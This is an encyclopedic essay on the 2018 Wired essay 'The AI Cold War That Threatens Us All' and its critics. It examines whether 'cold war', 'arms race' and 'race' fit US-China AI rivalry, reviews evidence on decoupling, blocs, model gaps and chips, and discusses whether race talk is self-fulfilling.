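# The "AI Cold War" essay by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, and its critics

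## What the 2018 essay argued and where its phrase came from

"The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" is an essay by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). The American technology magazine Wired published it on 23 October 2018. The essay popularized the phrase "AI cold war", the claim that this rivalry resembles the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, with two hostile and separated blocs. Thompson and Bremmer opposed such a war. They feared that one had begun to take shape, argued that it would help authoritarian governments, and urged the United States to cooperate with China. Critics have since objected that the framing misdescribes the rivalry and that talking of a cold war helps bring one about.

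Thompson was Wired's editor-in-chief at the time. He had written *The Hawk and the Dove* (2009), a history of the Cold War told through the American policymakers Paul Nitze and George Kennan. Bremmer is a political scientist and the president of Eurasia Group, which advises clients on political risk.

### The setting in 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI, under which China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Thompson and Bremmer traced the idea of an AI cold war to this plan.

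American policy towards China hardened in the same months. In December 2017, the Trump administration's National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor". Both parties in Washington have used that language ever since, according to *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing about the phrase "AI Cold War". In January 2018, the National Defense Strategy called for the Defense Department to invest heavily in military uses of AI, according to *The Future of Destruction*, an article from HDIAC, one of the department's information centres.

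Technology was also becoming the key issue in the escalating trade dispute and pushing aside more traditional complaints, according to *Seizing the moment for artificial intelligence* (Batson 2018), a note first written for investors in May of that year. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes Cold War comparisons as near-daily in Washington under Trump, alongside frequent talk of an "arms race".

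### The argument

In *Episode 77* of the podcast Voices in AI, Thompson recalled that twenty years earlier most people had expected technology to spread democracy. Instead, democracy had declined as technology advanced, though he did not know whether one had caused the other. He said the question behind the essay was whether AI would strengthen this trend, and whether China's focus on AI made an authoritarian future more likely.

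In the essay, he and Bremmer gave a gloomy answer. NextDraft's *AI, AI, Oh…*, a newsletter item from the week of publication, reproduces a passage in which they called AI in China "an incredibly powerful enabler of authoritarian rule". They also thought authoritarian states had an edge in building the technology. Democracy Digest's *Artificial intelligence* quotes them on two Chinese advantages, data and the ties between companies and the state. China had roughly three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, and those users spent nearly 50 times as much through mobile payments. A company like Tencent, whose WeChat app combines messaging, social media and banking, could therefore collect far more about each person than Facebook could. Communist Party committees had grown inside private firms, and in November 2017 the government had named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition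 company iFlytek to an "AI National Team", with the understanding that their breakthroughs would find a market.

The figures on phones and payments show how much Chinese consumers did online. They point to a Chinese lead in AI only if more data of this kind makes AI systems better across the board, and the argument relies heavily on that assumption. The point about company ties concerns who directs the technology once it exists, so it would matter even if Chinese systems were second best.

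The essay's title comes from the next step in its argument. The two countries' technology sectors were drawing apart, and Thompson and Bremmer argued that a permanent division would "only give techno-authoritarianism more room to grow" (quoted in He and Heeks). In his podcast interview, Thompson worried that China would shape surveillance technology according to values he did not share and then export it. He mentioned Venezuela, which had bought Chinese technology and hired Chinese engineers for a national identity card, and Zimbabwe, which had bought surveillance equipment. He also granted that it was an open question whether such exports would make the world worse, given how much prosperity China had created at home.

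Other countries would then have to pick a side. A government that built its networks and public services on one power's technology would find it hard to switch, and Thompson and Bremmer wrote that the resulting ties would look "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War".

Thompson and Bremmer wanted Americans to drop the cold war rhetoric and work with China on concrete rules and standards for AI, including standards on privacy and ethical use. Thompson repeated the advice in CUNY TV's *Will The Next World War Be Fought In Cyberspace?* (2019), an interview recorded in December 2018 and aired the next month. According to the program's summary, he called for a "technology embrace" of China to prevent a new cold war.

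A reader could accept that AI strengthens authoritarian rule and that China's leading companies follow the Party's priorities, yet conclude that the United States should cut China off from American technology and try to win. The essay's opposite conclusion also depends on believing that separation would help authoritarian governments more than engagement would, and that China would keep to shared standards once it had agreed to them. The first half of the essay's argument gives those two beliefs little support.

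### The headline

Thompson and Bremmer advised against an AI cold war, but the wording on the cover and the web page made it easier to read their essay as hawkish. In print, it appeared in Wired's November 2018 issue as "Divided We Fail". Magzter's *WIRED Magazine* (2018), an online newsstand's listing of the issue, gives the line beneath that title as "An AI cold war between the US and China could doom us all", which presents the cold war as a possibility. The online headline was "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", and its definite article implies that the cold war is already under way.

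Later writers could repeat the essay's forecast without its advice to cooperate. Anne-Marie Slaughter's *What Will Really Determine the Winner…* (New America, 2019) gives the essay one sentence, which says that Bremmer and Thompson foresee an "AI Cold War" in which countries must lock themselves into Chinese or American technology. It does not mention cooperation. Slaughter was more interested in whether people would stay in control of their machines, and suggested that this larger contest might subsume the one between the two countries. When Pacific Standard, a partner magazine, republished her article, its editors retitled it *Inside the U.S. and China's Incoming Artificial Intelligence Cold War*. This is a single case, but it shows how a headline could spread the phrase even when the article mentioned it only in passing. By then, Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy,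 had already asked writers to stop using the phrase.

### Cold war, arms race and AI race

Writers often use "AI race," "arms race" and "AI cold war" interchangeably, although they mean different things. "AI race," the broadest term, means that countries compete for a lead in AI that one of them can win. Stanford FSI's *The Myth of the AI Race* describes it as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. In an arms race, each side builds up its military strength because the other does. "AI cold war" adds hostility in all areas and the separation of the two sides into blocs.

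Any of these can exist without the others. Britain and Germany ran a naval arms race before 1914 while trading heavily with each other. The American and Soviet crewed Moon programmes were a race in the ordinary sense, with a finish line and a prize that was mostly prestige. So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the next. A Chinese lead in face recognition would help show who is ahead in the AI race, but not whether the two armed forces were building weapons in response to each other or whether the two economies were separating.

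The term "arms race" does not fit AI as a whole well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject it because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy, whereas an arms race concerns particular weapons. They accept that a race in AI could include an arms race in its military applications.

He and Heeks distinguish the terms by their effect on a debate. They say "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" bring in securitisation, while "AI race" and "AI competition" do not. To securitise an issue is to present it as a matter of national security, and the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. A government that subsidises chip factories to create jobs is conducting industrial policy. If it declares that the nation's safety depends on chips, and on that ground bans their export or turns away foreign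 researchers, it has securitised chips. He and Heeks think "cold war" goes further, because it also brings in militarisation, by which they mean military ideas, values and imagery, and invites people to look for parallels with the first Cold War.

The distinction is useful, but in practice "race" is less neutral than He and Heeks suggest. Politicians who speak of winning the AI race often mean military advantage as well as economic gain, and the word can then have the same effect as "arms race".

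### Who coined the phrase

Most accounts, including He and Heeks's, trace "AI cold war" to the Wired essay. Yet He and Heeks also quote Thompson and Bremmer as writing that by midsummer 2018 talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was pervasive in the American media. He and Heeks read the essay as tracing such talk to an article on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had published in The Atlantic that May. If so, Thompson and Bremmer were reporting on language that others were already using. They may still have been the first to use the exact phrase "AI cold war", or the first to use it where many people would notice.

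He and Heeks's method cannot establish where the phrase came from. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war" and kept 62 relevant academic publications that had appeared by 2024, excluding works that used the term outside international relations or discussed other pairs of powers, such as the United States and Russia. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they chose by judgement because there were too many to search systematically. This is a sound way to map scholars' arguments for and against the phrase, but a poor way to find the first newspaper column or conference talk that used it. Their evidence that the term spread after the essay is also weak. They found it in 12 Google Scholar sources from 2019 and 32 from 2024, but academic writing about AI grew enormously over those years, so the increase may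 have little to do with this phrase in particular.

In a footnote to *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) suggest another possible source for the term, or at least for its wide use: Kai-Fu Lee, the Taiwanese-born investor who once ran Google China. In the passage they quote, Lee objects to the comparison, calling an AI arms race "a grave mistake" and likening the AI boom to the spread of electricity. This is weak evidence that he coined the term, because the passage uses "arms race" and "Cold War" separately, never "AI cold war", and they cite it from a 2019 work, which came after the essay. It does show that someone could spread the metaphor by arguing against it, which is roughly what Thompson and Bremmer also did.

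Parts of the argument had appeared before October 2018. Nine months earlier, in *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War*, Straub (2018) worried that the world was entering, or already in, another cold war driven by AI. His adversaries were the United States and Russia, and he focused on weapons, including drones, cyberattacks and the possibility that states would let software decide on a nuclear counterattack. The political side of the argument appeared in July, when Nicholas Wright's Foreign Affairs article, summarised at the time in Democracy Digest's *AI prompts new competition*, predicted a struggle between liberal democracy and "digital authoritarianism". In August, *AI and the Return of Great Power Competition*, from the forecasting firm Stratfor, combined Wright's theme with a prediction that economic nationalism and a fight over standards would split the global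 technology sector.

The closest forerunner was Bremmer's own "global tech cold war", which Eurasia Group ranked third in its list of the year's top ten political risks, published on 2 January 2018. The entry, *Risk 3* by Bremmer and his colleague Cliff Kupchan (2018), described a race between the United States and China for breakthroughs in AI and supercomputing, and said that "the winner could well dominate the coming decades". They thought the race was close, since the United States had the best talent but Beijing was training many more technologists and had more control over its companies.

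Much of the later essay is already there. Bremmer and Kupchan expected third countries, including India, Brazil and countries in Africa and even Europe, to have to choose whose products and standards to adopt. They compared government contracts for security technology to past arms deals, because both create dependencies that turn into political ties. They also foresaw the break-up of what they called the tech commons, which would lead to near-monopolies in each sphere, less efficient markets and weaker defences against computer viruses. Bremmer did not use "cold war" to mean that fighting was near. In an interview that month, Carnegie Council's *Top Risks and Ethical Decisions 2018 with Eurasia Group's Ian Bremmer* (2018), he said a military war between the two countries was not in any way likely, but a technology war was increasingly so.

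The January entry and the October essay differ most in what they treat as the danger. Bremmer and Kupchan, writing for people with money at risk, described a contest with a very large prize and noted that fragmentation would make the new order messier, but they offered neither government advice. The essay treats the separation itself as the disaster, because it would help authoritarian rule, and gives the United States a reason to hold back from the contest. The two positions are logically compatible, since a prize can be worth having and the fight for it still ruinous, but they suggest opposite policies to a policymaker. Anyone who believes that the winner will dominate for decades has a strong reason to keep racing, whatever harm the split does.

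## Whether "cold war" and "arms race" describe the rivalry

The three terms rest on checkable claims: that the two economies are largely separate, that there are two opposing blocs, that each side can count the weapons, that there is a finish line, and that the rivals are similar in strength. All three terms assume similar strength, because a country that is far ahead has little reason to race. Some of these claims look stronger now than in 2018, and others look weaker.

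### Two separate economies

Graham Webster replied to the Wired headline eight weeks after it appeared. In MIT Technology Review's *The US and China aren't in a "cold war"* (2018), he listed it alongside similar phrases from The New York Times and argued that they all left out how much the two countries depended on each other. American and Soviet science had developed largely independently, whereas American and Chinese companies belonged to one global system of research and manufacturing. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had nearly shut down when the United States threatened to cut off its supply of American chips. Apple relied on Chinese parts and assembly, and earned a fifth of its revenue in China.

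Three months later Justin Sherman, like Webster a fellow at the think tank New America, made the same case about AI specifically in *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (Nextgov, 2019). He pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms and that Baidu belonged to a US-based consortium on AI safety.

Webster's Apple example supports him better than his ZTE example. Apple and China each had leverage over the other, whereas the United States could bring ZTE, a large Chinese company, close to collapse with comparatively little harm to itself. The ZTE case showed how entangled the two countries were, but it also gave China good reason to end its dependence.

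Robert Daly of the Kissinger Institute still thought cold war language was dangerous in 2021, but changed his mind within a year. In *China and the United States*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daly (2022) acknowledged that trade remained high and that American investment in China was growing. But he argued that both countries were decoupling their vital industries by separating supply chains and technology, and that security concerns now drove economic policy on both sides.

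Daly also has a looser idea of a cold war. He looks for a military build-up, a contest of ideas and a hostility around which both societies organise themselves, all of which can exist between countries that trade with each other. The scholars Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The New Cold War that Threatens to Turn Hot*, likewise thought it "no longer debatable" that a new cold war was beginning. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the term means. Daly's version may well describe relations between the two governments, but it fits the phrase "AI cold war" less well, since Thompson and Bremmer worried above all about the separation of the two technology sectors.

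That separation has come more slowly than the headlines of 2018 implied. In a newsletter from late November, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) named three American sources that Chinese AI companies had relied on for two years. They used Nvidia chips smuggled into China, rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside it, and trained their models on the outputs of the best American ones, a practice called distillation. That month the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three.

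Webster was right about the entanglement, which lasted for years after he wrote. But he was describing trade that both sides wanted and would have suffered from losing. By late 2026, much of what still connected the two AI industries was access that Washington was trying to cut off. His objection has weakened most for chips and AI models, where a rebuttal to the phrase "AI cold war" is most needed.

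### Two opposing blocs

Thompson and Bremmer expected that other countries would have to pick a side. Three months before their essay, Weber (2018) suggested in *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?* that the two AI powers' relations with everyone else might matter more than any arms race between them.

Bryson and Malikova tested the related assumption that only the United States and China matter. They kept hearing it in European policy debates, usually from people who concluded that Europe must side with the United States. Some of the evidence in circulation was wrong. One popular chart of technology companies grouped all the Asian firms under the label "China", which made China look about as strong as the United States. An academic reported showing it to twenty Dutch ambassadors.

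For their own comparison, Bryson and Malikova took the companies that had registered at least two international patents in 2019 in a category covering much of AI. They then added up patents and stock market values for four regions. The European Economic Area had about as many patents as China. On both measures the rest of the world far exceeded Europe and China together, and the United States far exceeded all the others combined. (The market values are in thousands of euros, so the figure of €586,961,000 for the European region, which includes the software company SAP, means about €587 billion.)

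The method leaves out public research institutes, and it counts Huawei's patents but not its market value, because Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange. Both choices probably make China look weaker than it was. The figures also measure capability, not allegiance. Most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact had no nuclear weapons, yet they formed blocs. Bryson and Malikova gave Europeans reason to think they had some bargaining power, but could not show whether Europe would have to choose a side, and said they had not disproved a new cold war.

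Their finding about Europe is also out of date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked AI models in October 2026. American companies held the top places, and the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. Their finding that the United States was well ahead of China has held up better.

Although there are two clear leaders, the rest of the world has not split into two camps. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes a growing number of countries that fear relying on others for AI, seek trusted suppliers and try to build their own industries. It forecasts a more multipolar and probably more fragmented market. Thompson and Bremmer also feared fragmentation, but they had a split in two in mind. Although Daly accepts the cold war label, he also doubts that firm blocs will form, because smaller countries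 have more experience and room to manoeuvre than they had in the mid-twentieth century.

Open-weight models also make it easier for countries to avoid choosing between the United States and China. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have focused on open models built on "good enough" technology. Once a government in Africa or South-East Asia has downloaded such a model, China cannot switch it off. The government can run it on American chips in its own data centre and replace it with another model the following year. The chips are harder to replace, so some dependence remains. Still, the cold war comparison requires two blocs, and there is less evidence for them than for anything else it requires.

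### A technology that can be counted like missiles

The usual objection to "arms race" is that AI is a general-purpose technology. For that reason, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, forecast many AI arms races among many countries and called a single face-off between the United States and China unlikely. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), Pascal and Hwang described machine learning as a toolbox, with tools for everything from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and denied that it was a strategic weapon. They expected it to bring only incremental improvements to drones and other military equipment for the foreseeable future.

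Counting weapons helped make the nuclear arms race manageable. Each superpower could estimate the other's missiles and sign treaties that capped them. Each also reached a point where it could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which made both more cautious. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, accept the term "AI arms race", but in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) they looked for a similar point in AI and could not identify one. In this respect the AI rivalry differs from the first Cold War, and it may be harder to end without a natural stopping point.

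The toolbox argument has lost some of its force since 2019, and Pascal and Hwang's expectation of incremental change now looks too cautious. A single model can now write software, work on scientific problems and do office tasks, and Artificial Analysis combines its results on all of these into one score. Some of the abilities of such models are also close to those of a weapon. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model given a software flaw can build a complete working attack from it.

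Chips, unlike software, can be usefully counted. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The estimate multiplies the performance of each company's AI chips by the number it makes.

A ratio like this resembles a missile count but is a poor guide to military strength, because the same chips can run a shopping assistant, a drug discovery programme or a targeting system. Sherman quoted R. David Edelman of MIT, who thought that export rules might never be able to separate military from civilian uses of AI. The objection to "arms race" therefore still stands for AI as a whole.

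### A finish line

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to win the AI race just as the United States had won the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, while AI has no comparable endpoint. They argue that a country that leads one year has to lead again the next. To win for good, it would have to permanently stop its rival from competing, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials who have this in mind should say so and stop calling it a race.

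Their other main point is that knowledge about AI spreads quickly, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors then knew where to put their effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Knowledge can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The American company Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models.

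Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead in AI products would last. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the leader, but AI models show little of this effect and customers can switch between them. If they are right, Bremmer and Kupchan were wrong to expect the winner to dominate for decades. Arbel and Tokson concede strong arguments on both sides.

Some technologies stay in few hands for decades. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. They consider AI different because those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper, while advances in AI spread through publications, online access and staff who change jobs. But frontier AI runs on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography. A rival may learn the ideas behind a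 model in four months but lack the capacity to train and run it at scale for many years. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, largely because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. Governments and companies can also limit some of the ways ideas leak, as the American move against distillation shows.

AI that improves itself is a harder case. If a system could design its own successor, which then did the same, a small lead might grow until no rival could close it. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that the supply of chips and electricity would limit the pace, and that a rival would start to catch up as soon as its own systems began to improve themselves. But the rival would catch up only if the leader's progress slowed, as it would with diminishing returns. If each side's systems doubled in capability every six months and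 one side started six months earlier, the follower would stay six months behind and half as capable, while the absolute difference between them kept growing.

The lack of a finish line is a good objection to most talk of an AI race, including the comparison with the Moon landing. It is weaker against people who expect self-improving AI soon, because they think what matters is who leads when self-improvement begins, and that a lead of a few months might be enough.

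### Rivals of similar strength

Allison and Schmidt made the best-known case that China was an equal. They called it a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and cited evidence including a 2018 face recognition contest in which Chinese teams took the top five places. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 116 in the United States, and in 2018 it filed 2.5 times as many AI patents. This last figure seems to contradict Bryson and Malikova, probably because they counted only international registrations, while many Chinese inventors file only at home. Allison and Schmidt themselves warned that not all patents are equal.

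In August 2020, Allison and Schmidt forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for about five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pull ahead. China should therefore have drawn level around 2025, but it had not done so by December 2026. Allison and Schmidt had, however, said that the forecast depended on how progress was made. China would have the advantage if progress came mainly from applying known methods to large amounts of data, and the United States would have it if progress came from breakthroughs. The large language models that followed were a breakthrough, and they also needed vast computing power, which Allison and Schmidt had ranked below talent.

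Estimates of the remaining gap vary a good deal. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available American model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in early November and 93 days on 3 December 2026, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from an American government testing centre, put that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in April.

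At the other extreme, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and CAISI belongs to the US government, so both have a stake in the result. A percentage is also hard to compare with a number of months, because a few points near the top of a test can take a long time to gain.

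Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The longer estimates deserve more weight because private tests make it much harder for developers to tune a model to the test or accidentally train it on the questions. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 to use mostly private material, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46.

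The gap also depends on the task. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Hacking is one of the skills that matter most to armed forces, and in the British and American test of it, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

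All these comparisons use models available to the public or outside testers, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months as the new American restrictions take hold.

A lag of three to nine months is short by the standards of the first Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and historians still treat the two as rivals in an arms race. The United States and China are therefore close enough in the quality of their published models for the comparison. They are much further apart in computing power, which limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once and therefore how much work the models can do. Allison and Schmidt expected the American lead in advanced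 chips to last through the 2020s, but they did not expect it to matter so much.

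## Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Critics of race language call the AI race a self-fulfilling prophecy. They fear that the belief that there is a race, false or unproven at first, will become true if enough people act on it.

### How talk could start a race

The argument is that when American leaders say their country is in a race with China, officials in Beijing conclude that Washington is unlikely to slow down for safety or accept limits on its AI programmes. They therefore spend more and share less. Washington notices, expects less restraint from Beijing, and speeds up in turn. Each government can then cite the other's acceleration as proof that the race was real all along.

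Scholars of international relations would recognise the later steps as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. This can happen without hostile intent on either side. A security dilemma can begin without any talk, for example when one state tests a new weapon, but the critics' distinctive claim is that talk can also start one.

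Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about talk of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which they wrote in November 2017, almost a year before the Wired essay. They argued that both the race narrative and an actual race could encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI.

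Some of the harm would not require a rival to respond. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their paper, argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. An American company that believes it is racing may cut short its safety tests even if nobody in Beijing has heard the speeches.

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", or self-fulfilling prophecy. In their account, each country's faster investment looks like aggressive intent to the other, and each new round of investment seems to confirm that the competition is urgent. They first write that the metaphor "may" work this way, but soon write that it "manufactures" a security dilemma. They do not name a Chinese decision that resulted from American talk of a race.

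In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say they think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build superintelligence, but that American talk and action could provoke it to do so. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI (artificial general intelligence), which could itself do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some writers think that the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, and Rendall and colleagues argue that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma. They see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI.

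### An example with invented numbers

A simple game shows what must be true for the argument to work. Two countries each decide whether to hold back on the most dangerous AI work or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the country choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

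Both countries do best if both hold back, so the only reason to race is the fear of holding back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above two thirds.

Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 0.8. Holding back then has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the government holds back. Then months of speeches about the AI race lower its estimate to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 instead of 4, even though the technology and both countries' aims are the same as before. Each is now right to expect the other to race, and neither can gain by stopping alone.

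The talk changes the government's choice only because it pushes the estimate below the threshold. If the estimate had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75, holding back would still have been the better choice, and a government that began at 0.4 would have raced even without the talk.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the leader gains lasting dominance, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3p. This is more than the expected payoff from restraint, 4p, for any possible value of p, so talk about the rival's intentions makes no difference. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 5 is better than 4. To prevent a race, the two countries would have to change the payoffs, for instance through an agreement that punished whoever broke it.

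Much of the dispute over race talk is about whether a country gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. In a 2024 case for racing that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it does, because a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. Arbel and Tokson think a country gains less from racing alone, because leads in AI do not last long. Rendall and colleagues also think it gains less, because building a superintelligence it cannot control would not benefit it.

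Race talk can also change what people believe this number to be. When President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, he is describing the prize, not China's plans. A listener who believes him may move from the first version of the game to the second, where reassurance about China is useless. Such claims could therefore do more lasting damage than claims that China is racing.

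The example also helps explain why people disagree about the effect of the Wired essay. Thompson and Bremmer warned that an AI cold war would be a disaster for both sides, which in the game lowers the value of mutual racing. If that value fell from 2 to 1, holding back would be the better choice whenever p was above one half, so each side could be more suspicious of the other and still do better by holding back. But they also told readers that the split had begun, which lowers p. Whether the essay calms or alarms people depends on which part they remember, and the headline emphasised the claim that the split had begun.

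Dropping the word "race" may therefore matter less than its critics suppose. Verity Harding directs the project behind a 2026 anthology on the arms race metaphor from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. She calls the framing of AI as a zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Yet she recommends comparing AI to the Space Race instead, because she thinks diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework with rules. Rivals can race and still show restraint on what matters most if each expects the other to keep some rules.

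### Whether China is already racing

Talk of a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the United States and China are not already racing. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they are racing to superintelligence. The researchers do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to get there first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win would be unlikely to do this.

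They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has become more sceptical since his paper with Cave and now describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States.

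The evidence from chips weakened when Washington moved against smuggled and rented chips in November 2026. The evidence from public behaviour is limited because a government racing in secret would behave the same way. The claim is also narrow. China plainly competes in AI, and someone could accept everything Rendall and colleagues write about superintelligence and still think "AI race" describes the wider contest well enough.

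In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued that China's central government also presents AI as a matter of national security, in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He linked this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival. These causes are mostly domestic, so Zeng's account counts against the idea that Chinese leaders see AI as a security matter only because Americans do. It does not show that they are racing to superintelligence, but American officials may still hear a challenge in speeches meant to spur provincial governments into action.

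### Two mistaken races

The evidence that words have caused an AI race is thin. The critics rely heavily on history, especially the missile gap. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. They called for a crash programme to catch up. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). The Army and Navy were among those who had doubted the gap, but their dissent had little influence.

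The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a large build-up. It is weaker evidence that the rival then responds in kind, because the Bulletin's article does not trace any Soviet decision to the American programme. The fear came from an overestimate of Soviet forces, which avoiding the word "race" would not have corrected.

The article's other example, the atomic bomb, comes closer to showing how fear of a race can help to start one. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany was building one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Soviet spies then stole secrets from the American project, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner and so helped to start a race between the two countries.

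Even so, the Bulletin's article judges that the scientists were right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A government can act sensibly on the evidence it has and still begin an unnecessary race. Better intelligence would have been the best protection in both cases, but it may be harder to get for AI. The article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that advances in AI are easy to fake and that countries might spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has.

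### What surveys can show

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages directly in a survey for GovAI (2019), a research centre on the governance of AI. They used a sample of 2,000 American adults, weighted to resemble the population, and registered their analysis in advance. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others, in three groups of about 500, each read one further message:

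- The nationalist message argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned of catastrophic accidents and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI and its possible benefits for the world.

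All participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The messages changed respondents' views little. In the control group, 49% agreed with more military investment, against 48% after the nationalist message, 46% after the war-risk message and 50% after the common-humanity message. Support for cooperation was about 49% in the control group, 46% after the nationalist message and 50% after the war-risk message.

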